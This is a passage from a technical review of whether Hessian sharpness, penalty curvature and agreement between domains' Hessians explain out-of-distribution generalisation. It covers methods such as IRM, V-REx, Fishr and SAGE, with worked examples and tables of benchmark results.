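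A quadratic penalty changes the Hessian at the point where the network ignores the feature. If it is strong enough, that point becomes stable and the feature disappears completely. A quartic penalty has no curvature there. It shrinks the feature's influence without ever reducing it to zero. For their simplest model, with weight decay μ, the influence at the end of training is

(|a| − √(μ(μ + k₂γ))) / (m + k₄γ)

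or zero if this is negative. Here a measures how well the feature predicts the label, m is the curvature of the ordinary loss, and γ is the feature's sensitivity to the domain. The strengths of the quadratic and quartic penalties are k₂ and k₄. With the values from one of their experiments (a = 0.5, μ = 0.2, m = 2.25 and γ = 1), the influence is 0.133 without a penalty. A quadratic penalty removes it entirely at k₂ = 1.05. A quartic penalty of the same strength reduces it only to 0.091, and even k₄ = 100 leaves 0.003.

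The IRMv1 and V-REx penalties both start with fourth-order terms around the point where the network ignores the spurious feature, so neither adds curvature there. For V-REx, this holds only if the domains have equal losses at that point, as they do in the three-domain example at w₁ = 1. In the linear model, which has only one weight on the feature, the V-REx penalty is quadratic in that weight and its curvature is large. A penalty's effect on λmax therefore depends on both its mathematical form and how the network's weights combine.

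The theory also predicts that V-REx will suppress a spurious feature gradually as the penalty weight increases. The effect of IRMv1 may instead rise and fall, with sudden drops at large penalty weights, because IRMv1 has a negative sixth-order term and a positive eighth-order term. Wang and colleagues found these patterns in the product model and broadly in small ReLU networks, though the changes occurred at different penalty weights in different networks.

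They also directly tested the smallest eigenvalue of the full objective's Hessian, which determines how slowly gradient descent recovers from a small disturbance. In the product model, the predicted number of recovery steps for eight objectives, including IRMv1 and V-REx, was within 0.6% of the measured number. This supports the local analysis, but only for a model far smaller than those used on DomainBed, and it is not evidence about λmax, the largest eigenvalue.

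A brief search found no published Hessian spectra of deep networks trained with IRM or V-REx, so the question remains open for nonlinear networks. The examples above give no reason to expect a single answer. Settling the question for any particular network would require measuring both Hessians at several penalty weights.

### A penalty without a Hessian at its target

Xie and colleagues changed V-REx slightly by penalising the standard deviation of the domain losses instead of their variance. Their method, Risk Variance Penalization (RVP), minimises

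R̄ + k · (standard deviation of the Rₑ)

They show that this is closely related to optimising for the worst weighted combination of the domain losses, where the weights add up to 1 but may be negative. At the ERM solution in the three-domain example, the losses are 1.12, 0.81 and 0.59. With k = 2, the RVP objective is 1.28, which equals a combination with weights of about 1.20, 0.23 and −0.43. The negative weight on the easiest domain represents an imaginary domain that differs from it more than any training domain does. Unlike β, k can be interpreted as the limit on how far the weights may move from equal.

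Taking the square root greatly changes the curvature. Near (1, 0), the variance is about 0.67w₂², a smooth valley, while the standard deviation is about 0.82|w₂|, which has a corner at zero. For any k above about 1.22, the corner is steep enough to outweigh the slope of the pooled loss, and the minimum lies exactly at (1, 0). The V-REx minimum only approaches that point as β grows.

At a corner the second derivative does not exist, so λmax is undefined at the point that RVP selects. Just beside the corner, λmax has ordinary values, about 2 on one side and 8 on the other when k = 2, but the loss rises much faster than curvature of that size would produce. Moving w₂ from 0 to −0.1 raises the objective by 0.30, while a λmax of 8 would account for a rise of only 0.04. The largest nearby rise in loss would still be a usable measure of sharpness here.

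### Combining flatness with invariance

Kim, Lim and Song (2022), in *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, argue that removing spurious features is not enough. A network that recognises ducks only by their webbed feet uses an invariant feature but fails on a swimming duck. They want the network to learn several invariant features, such as the feet, beak and tail, and propose that minima that are flat for every group of training data encourage this.

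Their method, ASGDRO, combines adaptive SAM with group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. In the 2022 version, each update perturbs the weights using the gradient of the pooled loss, computes every group's loss at the perturbed point, and gives more weight to the groups with the highest losses. The 2025 version of *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* defines a separate perturbation for each domain. For a small radius ρ, its objective is approximately

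the largest value, over all domains, of Rₑ + ρ‖gₑ‖

The approximation contains the length of each domain's gradient but no second derivatives, so it gives no direct reason to expect λmax to fall. However, Kim and colleagues report a Hessian analysis and conclude that ASGDRO finds flat minima shared by all groups.

A theorem in the 2025 version supports the argument about multiple features. For a linear model with several equally useful invariant features, the ASGDRO objective is lowest when the model gives them equal weight. The proof assumes that the model has already discarded all spurious features. The result also depends on a term proportional to the gradient, which vanishes once the model fits the data exactly.

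Penalising each domain's gradient to flatten its loss can make a predictor less invariant when a spurious feature is still available. In the three-domain example, GroupDRO alone selects (1, 0), because the loss in the domain with s = 0 cannot fall below 1. But in the domain with s = 1, the gradient at (1, 0) has length 2, since using the spurious feature x₂ would reduce the loss there. With ρ = 0.1 and no adaptive scaling, the approximate ASGDRO objective is therefore lowest with a small weight on x₂, about 0.08.

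The experimental results are nevertheless good. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in per cent. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, grouped by which demographic identities they mention.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0 | 63.7 | 47.8 | 56.0 |
| Adaptive SAM | 34.1 | 72.4 | 46.5 | 58.9 |
| IRM | 70.3 | 75.6 | 77.8 | 66.3 |
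| V-REx | 70.2 | 73.6 | 86.7 | 64.9 |
| GroupDRO | 68.6 | 90.6 | 87.2 | 70.0 |
| ASGDRO | 74.2 | 91.4 | 91.0 | 71.8 |

Adaptive SAM alone beats ERM on three of the four datasets but trails every invariance method on all four, so seeking flatness without group information does not solve the problem of spurious features. Adding flatness-seeking to GroupDRO, as ASGDRO does, is associated with a further gain of 0.8 to 5.6 points. The size of this gain is uncertain because Kim and colleagues ran and tuned adaptive SAM and ASGDRO themselves but took the figures for ERM, IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO from earlier papers.

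Most of these tests also differ from DomainBed. On Waterbirds and CelebA, every test group occurs in the training data, though sometimes rarely. The results therefore concern a change in the proportions of known groups more than performance on an unseen domain.

### Failures that curvature does not explain

Low training loss can make both the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties small, whatever features the network uses. Yoshida and Slavakis prove that if the training losses add up to at most δ, the squared slope in the IRMv1 penalty is at most 2Lδ in every training domain, where L is an upper bound on the curvature of the loss with respect to π. This is because a non-negative function can be steep where its value is close to zero only if it also curves sharply. With L = 1 and δ = 0.01, the squared slope is at most 0.02. The V-REx penalty is also small, because losses between 0 and 0.01 have a variance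 of at most 0.000025. A large network that memorises its training data can therefore keep both penalties small while relying on a spurious feature.

Too few domains can also make a spurious solution look invariant. Suppose we remove the domain with s = 0 from the linear example, leaving s = 0.5 and s = 1. The best coefficient for predicting y from x₂ alone is 2/3 in both domains, so the weights (0, 2/3) satisfy the IRMv1 condition. Their average training loss is 1.00, the same as for the invariant weights, but their test loss is 6.00. V-REx has a different spurious solution at (1, 2/3), where both training losses are exactly 1.00 and the test loss is 3.67. ERM does better than either, with a test loss of 2.89. The pooled λmax is 5.20 at all of these points, so it can't be used to identify the spurious solutions.

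*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the scalar form of IRM can fail like this even when the invariant feature is the better predictor in every training domain. In one case, the invariant feature is wrong 10% of the time in every domain, while the non-invariant feature is wrong 20% of the time in one training domain and 25% in the other. The scalar form of IRM then relies on the non-invariant feature even more than ERM does. More training domains do not help unless the non-invariant feature's average error rate is between 29% and 71%. Xie and colleagues also cite a proof by Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) that IRM can fail catastrophically unless the test domains are similar enough to the training domains.

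IRM also offers little protection against pure covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes. A predictor that uses all of the input then already satisfies the IRM condition, so the penalty does not favour one predictor over another. The V-REx paper tested this on three versions of Colored MNIST in which the training domains also contained different proportions of classes, digits or shades of colour. V-REx did better than IRM on all three. To rule out poor tuning, the researchers tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance. At strong imbalance, IRM never beat chance, and V-REx beat it in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials for the three versions.

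On more ordinary image data, the penalties make little difference either way. In the DomainBed runs that the V-REx paper reports, with settings chosen on the training domains, the three methods scored as follows, in per cent:

| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 |
| V-REx | 52.1 | 77.9 | 85.8 | 66.7 |

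The gap between the best and worst method never exceeds 1.4 points, and on Colored MNIST it is only 0.3.

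## Does agreement between the domains' Hessians matter more than their size?

Suppose two training domains share the same best weights and both have zero loss there. In a mismatched pair, the domains' Hessians are diag(10, 1) and diag(1, 10), where diag(a, b) is the diagonal matrix with curvatures a and b along the two weights. In a matched pair, both Hessians are diag(10, 1). λmax is 10 in all of these domains.

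If the second weight moves by 0.4, the loss rises by 0.08 in both domains of the matched pair. In the mismatched pair, it rises by 0.08 in one domain and by 0.8 in the other, so weights that still work well in the first domain may work badly in the second. Several researchers argue that transfer to new domains depends more on agreement between the domains' Hessians than on sharpness. The λmax of the pooled loss gives the opposite ranking, because it is lower for the mismatched pair (5.5) than for the matched one (10).

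### An inconsistency score

In *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020) conjecture that a minimum that exists only when several domains are pooled is often a patchwork of shortcuts that each work in only one domain. They give the example of two second-hand books of chess puzzles, one with the solutions marked by red arrows and the other with the solutions handwritten by a previous owner. A learner can solve every puzzle by following the arrows in one book and reading the notes in the other, but this fails with a third book.

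They score the inconsistency of a minimum as follows:

1. Choose a domain A and a tolerance ε.
2. Find all the weights that can be reached from the minimum without A's loss ever changing by more than ε.
3. Among these weights, find the largest difference between A's loss and the loss of another domain, B.
4. Repeat for every ordered pair of domains and keep the largest result.

With ε = 0.1, the second weight can move by about 0.45 before the loss under diag(10, 1) reaches 0.1. At that point the loss under diag(1, 10) is 1.0, so the mismatched pair scores 0.9, while the matched pair scores zero.

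*Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2022) derives a simple formula for a closely related score. If the Hessians are diagonal and the losses at the minimum are zero, the highest loss B can reach is ε times the largest ratio of B's curvature to A's along any weight. That largest ratio is 10 for the mismatched pair and 1 for the matched one.

Multiplying every curvature in both domains by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged. The rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used against λmax also leaves it unchanged, because it changes the curvature along a given weight by the same factor in every domain. This is an advantage over λmax, but most curvatures in a trained network are tiny, and the ratio of two tiny curvatures can be very large even when neither has any practical effect.

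### AND-mask

To avoid inconsistent minima, Parascandolo and colleagues first consider replacing the average of the domains' gradients with their geometric mean, which is small if any one of them is small. Their practical method, AND-mask, is simpler. It compares the signs of each weight's gradient across domains. If enough of them agree, it updates the weight using the average gradient as usual, and otherwise it leaves the weight unchanged.

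The simplification discards most of the information about curvature. In the mismatched pair, the gradients from both domains always move each weight towards the same minimum, so the gradient signs always agree and the mask blocks nothing. AND-mask therefore detects when domains would move a weight in opposite directions, but not the difference in curvature that gave this pair its high score.

The vote is also weak when there are few domains. If the signs are random, three domains all agree a quarter of the time, compared with once in 512 times for ten domains. Most DomainBed datasets have three training domains.

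Parascandolo and colleagues report that AND-mask generalised to new domains on a synthetic task where several standard regularisers failed, and improved results on unseen levels of a video game. But Ramé and colleagues list it below ERM on all five real-image datasets in DomainBed. They also describe "dead zones", where the mask blocks so many weights that training gets stuck.

### Matching gradient variances with Fishr

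Fishr compares the gradients of individual training examples. For each domain, it computes the variance of every gradient component across the examples, which gives a vector vₑ with one entry per weight. It then adds to the average loss

λ · average over domains of ‖vₑ − v̄‖²

where v̄ is the mean of these vectors and λ is the penalty weight (not an eigenvalue). Three approximations connect the variances to the Hessian:

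1. Under cross-entropy, the Hessian is close to the Fisher information matrix, an average of products of gradient components with labels drawn from the network's own predictions.
2. Using the real labels instead gives the "empirical" Fisher matrix.
3. Where the average gradient is zero, the empirical Fisher matrix equals the covariance matrix of the gradients, and its diagonal contains their variances.

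Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that theory does not fully justify the second step, which requires the predicted probabilities to match the true label frequencies. On Colored MNIST, they found a cosine similarity above 0.996 between the gradient variances and the Hessian's diagonal in an ERM network. The two are therefore nearly proportional, but they may still differ in overall size, which cosine similarity ignores.

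The one-weight colour classifier from earlier has the same curvature, 0.128, in both training domains and the test domain, because the second derivative with respect to a final-layer weight depends on the inputs and predictions but not on the labels. Matching the Hessians would therefore not penalise this classifier for relying on a spurious feature.

The gradient variance does depend on the labels. For the colour classifier, it is 0.09 in the domain where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and 0.16 where it agrees 80% of the time. For the equivalent shape classifier, it is 0.188 in both domains. In this example, Fishr penalises colour and spares shape because the gradient variance differs from the Hessian.

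In the Colored MNIST experiments, Fishr reduced the squared distance between the two domains' Hessian diagonals from 0.29 to 0.00027. It also reduced the squared difference between their losses from 0.01 to 0.0000038. V-REx targets the difference in losses directly, so the experiment cannot show which kind of agreement helped.

### A bound based on the difference between Hessians

Hemati, Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization*, study the classifier head, the final layer that turns features into predictions. Their theory uses an existing quantity, the transfer measure. Consider every head whose loss in the source domain is within δ of the lowest possible. The transfer measure is the largest amount by which any such head's excess loss in the target domain exceeds its excess loss in the source domain. They prove that, for small r,

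transfer measure ≤ ½ r² ‖H_T − H_S‖, with r² = 2δ/μ

H_T and H_S are the target and source Hessians, the norm is the largest absolute eigenvalue of their difference, and μ is a lower limit on the source curvature. The published theorem gives r = 2δ/μ, but its proof leads to r = √(2δ/μ). For the mismatched pair with δ = 0.1, r² is 0.2 and the norm is 9, so the bound is 0.9, which is also the exact value. For the matched pair, the bound is zero.

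The theorem assumes that the source and target losses have the same minimiser. It therefore doesn't cover the usual argument for flatness, which assumes that the minimum shifts between domains, or a head that uses colour when the colours are reversed. The bound can also be too pessimistic. If the source Hessian is diag(10, 10) and the target Hessian is diag(1, 1), every head that is nearly optimal in the source domain does at least as well in the target domain, but the norm of the difference between the Hessians is still 9.

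The target domain is unavailable during training, so Hemati and colleagues match the training domains to one another. Both of their methods match the domains' gradients. HGP also matches the product of each domain's Hessian and gradient, but this product becomes uninformative as the gradients shrink. The other method, Hutchinson, also matches the diagonals of the Hessians, which it estimates with the random sign vectors used earlier for the trace.

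### Earlier methods as partial alignment

Hemati and colleagues also write out the head's derivatives to show what the earlier methods match. The gradient contains the prediction errors, alone and multiplied by the features. With two classes, the Hessian with respect to the head's weights is the average of p(1 − p)xxᵀ, where x is the feature vector and p is the predicted probability.

| Method | What it brings closer across domains | Relation to the head's derivatives |
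|---|---|---|
| V-REx | average losses | indirect, through the prediction errors |
| IRM | gradients, by pushing each towards zero | gradient |
| CORAL | means and covariances of the features | Hessian without the factor p(1 − p) |
| Fishr | gradient variances | approximate diagonal of the Hessian |
| Hutchinson | gradients and Hessian diagonals | both |

The account explains CORAL well. If every prediction were equally confident, matching the second moments of the features would match the Hessians exactly. The account fits V-REx less well, because a domain with errors of +0.5 and −0.5 has the same average error as a domain with no errors, but a higher loss.

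In *Moment Alignment*, Chen, Si and colleagues (2025; not the Landscaper group) extend the theory to several training domains and to cases with no shared minimiser. Without a shared minimiser, the bound also depends on how much the domains' gradients and excess losses differ. They assume that the test domain is a mixture of the training domains. Colored MNIST violates this assumption because the link between colour and label reverses in the test domain.

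### Accuracy on Colored MNIST

Ramé and colleagues and Hemati and colleagues both used the training settings that had been tuned for IRM and replaced only the penalty. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4 | 14.0 |
| IRM | 71.0 | 65.6 |
| V-REx | 71.7 | 67.2 |
| HGP | 71.0 | 69.4 |
| Fishr, classifier head only | 71.0 | 69.5 |
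| Fishr, all weights | 69.6 | 71.2 |
| Hutchinson | 61.7 | 74.0 |

The Hutchinson network has probably learned to use colour in the opposite direction. Its 74.0% test accuracy is close to the 75% that a perfect shape classifier would reach, but a network that ignored colour would score about the same in every domain. This one scores 12 points higher in the test domain, where the colours are reversed, than in training. Using colour this way helps here but would hurt in a domain where colour agreed with the label.

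When Hemati and colleagues raised the penalty weights at step 190, the distance between the two domains' Hessians fell sharply and test accuracy rose immediately. The weight on gradient matching rose at the same step, so the gain in accuracy cannot be attributed to the Hessians alone.

### Gains over ERM on DomainBed

The next table compares each method's average accuracy with that of ERM in the same paper. CMA, the method of Chen and colleagues, computes the head's gradient and Hessian exactly from formulas.

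| Method | Datasets | Data used to choose settings | ERM | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND-mask | 7 | test domain | 68.7 | 67.5 |
| Fishr | 7 | test domain | 68.7 | 70.8 |
| Hutchinson | 4 | each training domain held out in turn | 66.6 | 68.5 |
| CMA | 5 | test domain | 69.2 | 71.5 |
| CMA | 5 | held-back training images | 68.1 | 68.3 |

Three-quarters of Fishr's gain comes from Colored MNIST. On the five datasets of real images, it gains 0.7 points on average, even with settings chosen on the test domain.

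The CMA results are the most informative because CMA does not approximate the Hessian. With settings chosen on training images, it gained only 0.2 points over ERM and did slightly worse than Fishr, at 68.6%. Chen and colleagues tried only five combinations of settings per method, instead of the usual 20, so small differences could easily change with more tuning.

The 1.9-point gain from Hutchinson's method is the best evidence on real images that matching Hessians helps. Hemati and colleagues also removed each penalty in turn, using sketches as the unseen domain of PACS. Accuracy was 81.4% with both penalties, 79.4% with Hessian matching alone and 77.0% with gradient matching alone. This supports a separate role for the Hessian, although the results come from only one test domain.

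### Splitting excess risk into alignment and curvature

Ballas and Diou (2026), in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, treat the training domains as K independent draws from a larger population of domains. They ask how much higher the average loss over that population is at the trained weights than at the best weights. If random noise with standard deviation σ is also added to each trained weight, the expected excess is approximately

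tr(H̄⁻¹Σ) / (2K) + σ² tr(H̄) / 2

Here tr is the trace, H̄ is the mean Hessian and Σ is the covariance of the domains' gradients, both taken at the best weights. The first term measures alignment. If the domains' gradients differ at the best weights, a sample of K domains has an average gradient that is not quite zero, and the trained weights are displaced from the best ones. The second term is the average rise in loss caused by the noise.

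With one weight, a gradient variance of 1, three domains and σ = 0.1, the terms are:

| Curvature | Alignment term | Curvature term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.005 | 0.172 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.030 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.500 | 0.502 |

Lowering the curvature from 6 to 1 triples the total, because the same disagreement between gradients moves the minimum further when the loss is flatter. This extends the fixed-gradient case, derived earlier for a single shift, to a random sample of domains.

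Ballas and Diou also show that neither trace bounds the other. For two domains with losses θ²/40 + θ and θ²/40 − θ, the curvature is 0.05, but the alignment trace is 20. If the curvature is 10 and the gradients are ±1, the alignment trace is 0.1. A method that targets only flatness can therefore leave a large error from misalignment.

The trade-off depends on the gradients staying the same while the curvature falls. If the curvature falls because a layer was rescaled, the gradients shrink too, and the alignment term does not change. The curvature term is also weaker support for flatness than the paper's title suggests. It contains the trace rather than λmax, and it comes entirely from the added noise, so it disappears if the network uses exactly the weights that training produced.

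The theorem also does not support Hessian matching, because its alignment term concerns gradients. The matched and mismatched pairs both have zero gradients at the shared minimum and a mean Hessian with a trace of 11, so the formula gives them the same excess risk.

The approximation also needs many domains. Ballas and Diou construct an example with a reliable but noisy feature and a spurious but clean one. The spurious feature's relation to the label is reversed in half of the domains. Three domains drawn at random are all of the same type a quarter of the time, and a model trained on them then relies almost entirely on the spurious feature. Without added noise, the formula gives an average excess loss of 0.135, but an exact calculation for three domains gives 0.172.

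### SAGE

Ballas and Diou's training method, SAGE, has one component for each term. The first takes the gradient at perturbed weights, as SAM does, but changes the perturbation so that all the main directions of a layer's gradient matrix count equally, and scales the perturbation to the size of the layer's weights. The second adds random noise to the gradient before the training step. The noise is larger when the domains' gradients point in different directions, which is meant to push training out of regions where the domains conflict.

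Starting from CLIP, SAGE averaged 78.9% accuracy on the five DomainBed datasets that don't use MNIST digits, compared with 75.5% for ERM and 76.2% for SAM. The baseline figures come from another paper, so differences in set-up may explain part of SAGE's lead.

The OfficeHome ablation gives little support to the alignment component, the noise, which is the only part of SAGE that responds to disagreement between domains. SAGE reached 87.1% with the noise and 86.8% without it, while ERM reached 84.1%, so nine-tenths of the gain over ERM remained without the noise. Ballas and Diou also acknowledge that they have not proved that either of SAGE's components reduces its intended term.

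### Small heads and few domains

The Hessian-matching methods used on DomainBed cover only a small part of the network. On PACS, the head of Ramé and colleagues' network has 14,343 weights, less than 0.1% of the total. They restricted Fishr to the head because storing every example's gradient for the whole network took too much memory. They also suggest that matching all the weights could do harm, because earlier layers may need to respond differently to photographs and sketches. But agreement between the heads' Hessians is weak evidence that the full loss surfaces agree.

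Rescaling is a problem for the head's Hessian too. Dividing all the features by 10 and multiplying the head's weights by 10 cuts the difference between the domains' Hessians to a hundredth without changing any prediction. In Hemati and colleagues' bound, μ falls by the same factor, which cancels the reduction. Their training penalty leaves out μ, so a network can reduce the penalty by rescaling without transferring any better.

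With only three training domains, agreement may also reflect which domains were available. Three sets of photographs can have similar Hessians and still differ greatly from sketches. A fair comparison with λmax would need networks that have the same λmax but differ in Hessian agreement, and none of these experiments includes such networks. The main reasons to prefer agreement over size are therefore its better behaviour under rescaling and modest gains in accuracy.

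## Across many trained models, does lower sharpness go with better out-of-distribution accuracy?

Lower sharpness does not reliably go with better out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. In most of the large comparisons, flatter networks do no better on unseen data sources than sharper ones, and in several they do clearly worse. The comparisons that favour flatness mostly involve networks trained with the same recipe. Nearly all of the OOD studies use a sharpness measure other than λmax, so the most direct evidence about λmax comes from ordinary test data.

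### λmax and ordinary test accuracy

Kaur and colleagues varied common training settings and measured both λmax and accuracy on ordinary test images. Most of their networks were VGG-11s, an older type of convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation. To test dropout, which switches off each hidden unit with a chosen probability at every training step, they trained a small fully connected network on pictures of clothing.

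| Change | λmax | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batches of 100 | falls | rises |
| Higher learning rate, batches of 5,000 | falls | levels off |
| Larger SAM radius, batches of 100 | falls | rises |
| Larger SAM radius, batches of 5,000 | falls | no gain, sometimes a small loss |
| Dropout raised to 20% | falls | rises slightly |
| Dropout raised to 70% | falls further | falls |
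| Batch normalisation added, high learning rate | about the same | rises |
| Batch normalisation added, low learning rate | about the same or slightly lower | falls |

With small batches, the results for the learning rate and SAM are what we would expect if flatness helped. The benefit of a higher learning rate shrank gradually as the batches grew, although λmax kept falling. Some small-batch and large-batch runs ended with a similar λmax, but the small-batch networks were much more accurate.

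Noise in the training updates fits these results better. The average gradient over 100 images varies more from batch to batch than the average over 5,000, and a higher learning rate amplifies this variation. Kaur and colleagues confirmed a known rule that, with small batches, test accuracy depends mainly on the ratio of batch size to learning rate. For example, batches of 100 with a learning rate of 0.005 have the same ratio as batches of 500 with a rate of 0.025. Networks with the same ratio reached similar accuracy, but those with the higher learning rate had a lower λmax.

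If a lower λmax raised accuracy by itself, any change that lowers λmax should help unless it also harms accuracy in some other way. Heavy dropout probably does, because it removes most of the hidden units at each step. A higher learning rate with large batches has no equally obvious drawback.

The SAM result does not hold for every network. When Kaur and colleagues added batch normalisation, SAM improved accuracy with large batches too, although they ran each setting only once. They also warn that their findings may not apply to other measures of flatness, such as the trace.

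### Twelve thousand ERM networks

Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, looked for measures that predict which ERM networks will do well on a hidden domain. They trained about 12,000 networks on Rotated MNIST, VLCS and PACS. For each set of training domains, they drew 100 random combinations of batch size, learning rate, weight decay and, for the larger networks, dropout.

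They scored each measure by its Spearman correlation with error on the hidden domain, averaged over the choices of hidden domain. Spearman correlation is a rank correlation like Kendall's τ, but it is usually somewhat larger for the same data. They then combined each measure with the error on held-back images from the training domains, first using one formula for all datasets and then fitting a separate formula for each hidden domain.

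| Measure | Alone | Combined, one formula | Combined, separate formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on held-back training-domain images | 0.712 | – | – |
| Entropy of predictions on the hidden domain | 0.734 | 0.777 | 0.812 |
| Fisher alignment | 0.441 | 0.092 | 0.727 |
| Sharpness | 0.117 | 0.710 | 0.713 |

Sharpness correlates only weakly with error on the hidden domain. It also adds almost nothing to what can be predicted from the error on held-back images from the training domains. Combining the two measures gives scores of 0.710 and 0.713, compared with 0.712 for held-back error alone.

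The main text leaves the definition of sharpness to a supplement, so we can't assume the score is for λmax. All the networks trained for 5,000 steps, but with very different settings and no requirement to reach the same training loss, so their sharpness is hard to compare.

### Why Fisher alignment can predict when sharpness does not

The Fisher information matrix measures how sensitive a network's outputs are to changes in its weights. Under cross-entropy it is closely related to the Hessian, but Fisher alignment scored 0.441 and sharpness only 0.117 because they measure different things. Sharpness is the size of the curvature on one set of data. Fisher alignment compares the Fisher matrix on the training domains with the one on the hidden domain, so it measures whether the network is sensitive to the same weight changes on both.

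The matched and mismatched pairs described earlier illustrate the difference, if we take each pair as one network's Fisher matrices on the training data and on the hidden domain. Every matrix has a largest eigenvalue of 10, but the cosine similarity between the two matrices in a pair, each treated as a list of numbers, is 1 for the matched pair and 0.20 for the mismatched pair.

This supports the argument in the previous section that agreement between domains matters more than the size of the curvature, but the comparison is uneven. Unlike a sharpness measure computed on the training data, Fisher alignment uses unlabelled images from the hidden domain. Vedantam and colleagues also report only the best-scoring measure from each family.

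Fisher alignment is not a dependable predictor either. Its correlation was 0.585 on Rotated MNIST, 0.368 on VLCS and 0.212 on PACS, and using a single formula for all datasets reduced the combined score to 0.092. Entropy, which is high when a network spreads its probability over many classes, was the strongest single measure. But it also requires images from the hidden domain, and it predicted less well than the held-back error on VLCS and PACS.

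### Vision transformers on shifted versions of ImageNet

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared sharpness with accuracy in several groups of existing networks, three of which classify ImageNet pictures:

- 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet from scratch, with different data augmentation, weight decay, dropout and final learning rates. Their test errors range from 21.8% to 37.2%.
- 54 similar transformers trained first on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection, and then on ImageNet.
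- 72 versions of CLIP, made up of the original model and 71 copies fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings.

They tested these networks on ImageNet and on several shifted datasets. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches. ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier networks misclassified, and ObjectNet shows household objects from unusual angles and in unusual places.

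All the ImageNet results use adaptive sharpness, rather than raw λmax. Adaptive sharpness scales each perturbation to the size of the weight. In the main version, every weight may change by up to 0.2% of its value, and the sharpness is the largest rise in loss found by a 20-step search. Andriushchenko and colleagues averaged this over eight batches of 256 training images. Many of these networks had not reached zero training error, so the rise in loss may reflect the gradient as well as the curvature.

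The table gives Kendall's τ between this sharpness and test error. A positive value means that flatter networks tend to have lower test error.

| Networks | Logits normalised? | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 from scratch | yes | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| 56 from scratch | no | −0.42 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.41 | −0.45 |
| 54 from ImageNet-21k | yes | −0.48 | −0.46 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.44 |
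| 54 from ImageNet-21k | no | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.11 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| 72 from CLIP | yes | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| 72 from CLIP | no | 0.20 | −0.51 | −0.18 | −0.58 | −0.51 |

For groups of this size, chance alone would produce a τ beyond ±0.2 less than 5% of the time. On the shifted datasets, none of the positive values is close to 0.2, while most of the negative values are below −0.2. The value of −0.58 for CLIP on ImageNet-A means the sharper network had the lower error in 79% of pairs.

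The CLIP networks also show that a result on ordinary test data may not carry over to shifted data. The correlation was slightly positive or close to zero on ImageNet itself, but negative on all four shifted datasets.

Average-case adaptive sharpness with normalised logits gave the strongest support for flatness. For the 56 networks trained from scratch, its τ was between 0.29 and 0.43 on the four shifted datasets. Without normalisation, at the smallest radius, τ for the same networks was between −0.60 and −0.40. For the networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, τ was negative even with normalisation, between −0.25 and −0.06.

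Combining the two groups of ImageNet transformers further weakens the case that flatness predicts generalisation. The networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k generalise better but have much higher worst-case sharpness, so sharpness does not explain the benefit of the larger pretraining dataset.

These results also count against the weaker claim that the flattest networks always do well. Among the networks trained from scratch, low average-case sharpness with normalised logits went with low error on ImageNet and on a newly collected ImageNet test set. But on each of the other shifted datasets, some networks with low sharpness had higher error.

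### Fifty BERT networks that differ only in their random seed

Andriushchenko and colleagues also studied 50 copies of the language model BERT, each fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same training data and settings and differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

All the copies did about equally well on ordinary test sentences from the MNLI dataset. They differed greatly on HANS, a dataset designed to expose shortcuts such as relying on shared words. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" shares nearly all its words with "The judge thanked the lawyer", but the second sentence does not follow from the first. On HANS examples of this type, the copies' error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

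Worst-case adaptive sharpness was almost useless for telling these networks apart. At the radius used for the main results, its τ was at most 0.04 on every task and negative on all three HANS categories. Average-case sharpness gave more varied results, with τ ranging from −0.58 on the word-overlap category to 0.24 on another. On word overlap, its τ was negative at every radius and with both kinds of logits.

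### The closest OOD test of λmax

The ImageNet and BERT results may have arisen because the networks were too far from a minimum, or because large datasets and transformers behave unusually. To test these explanations, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNets and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. They varied the learning rate, the SAM radius, data augmentation and mixup, which trains on blends of two images. They measured OOD accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions, such as blur and noise.

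This comparison includes ordinary, unscaled sharpness, whose worst-case version is the closest substitute for λmax in any of these OOD comparisons. The table gives τ between sharpness and error at the smallest radius tested. As before, a positive value means that flatter models tended to have lower error.

| Sharpness measure | ResNets, ordinary test | ResNets, corrupted | Transformers, ordinary test | Transformers, corrupted |
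|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case, unscaled | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.59 | −0.62 |
| Average-case, unscaled | 0.14 | 0.04 | −0.45 | −0.54 |
| Worst-case, adaptive | −0.36 | −0.39 | −0.64 | −0.53 |
| Worst-case, adaptive, normalised logits | 0.19 | 0.14 | −0.21 | −0.12 |

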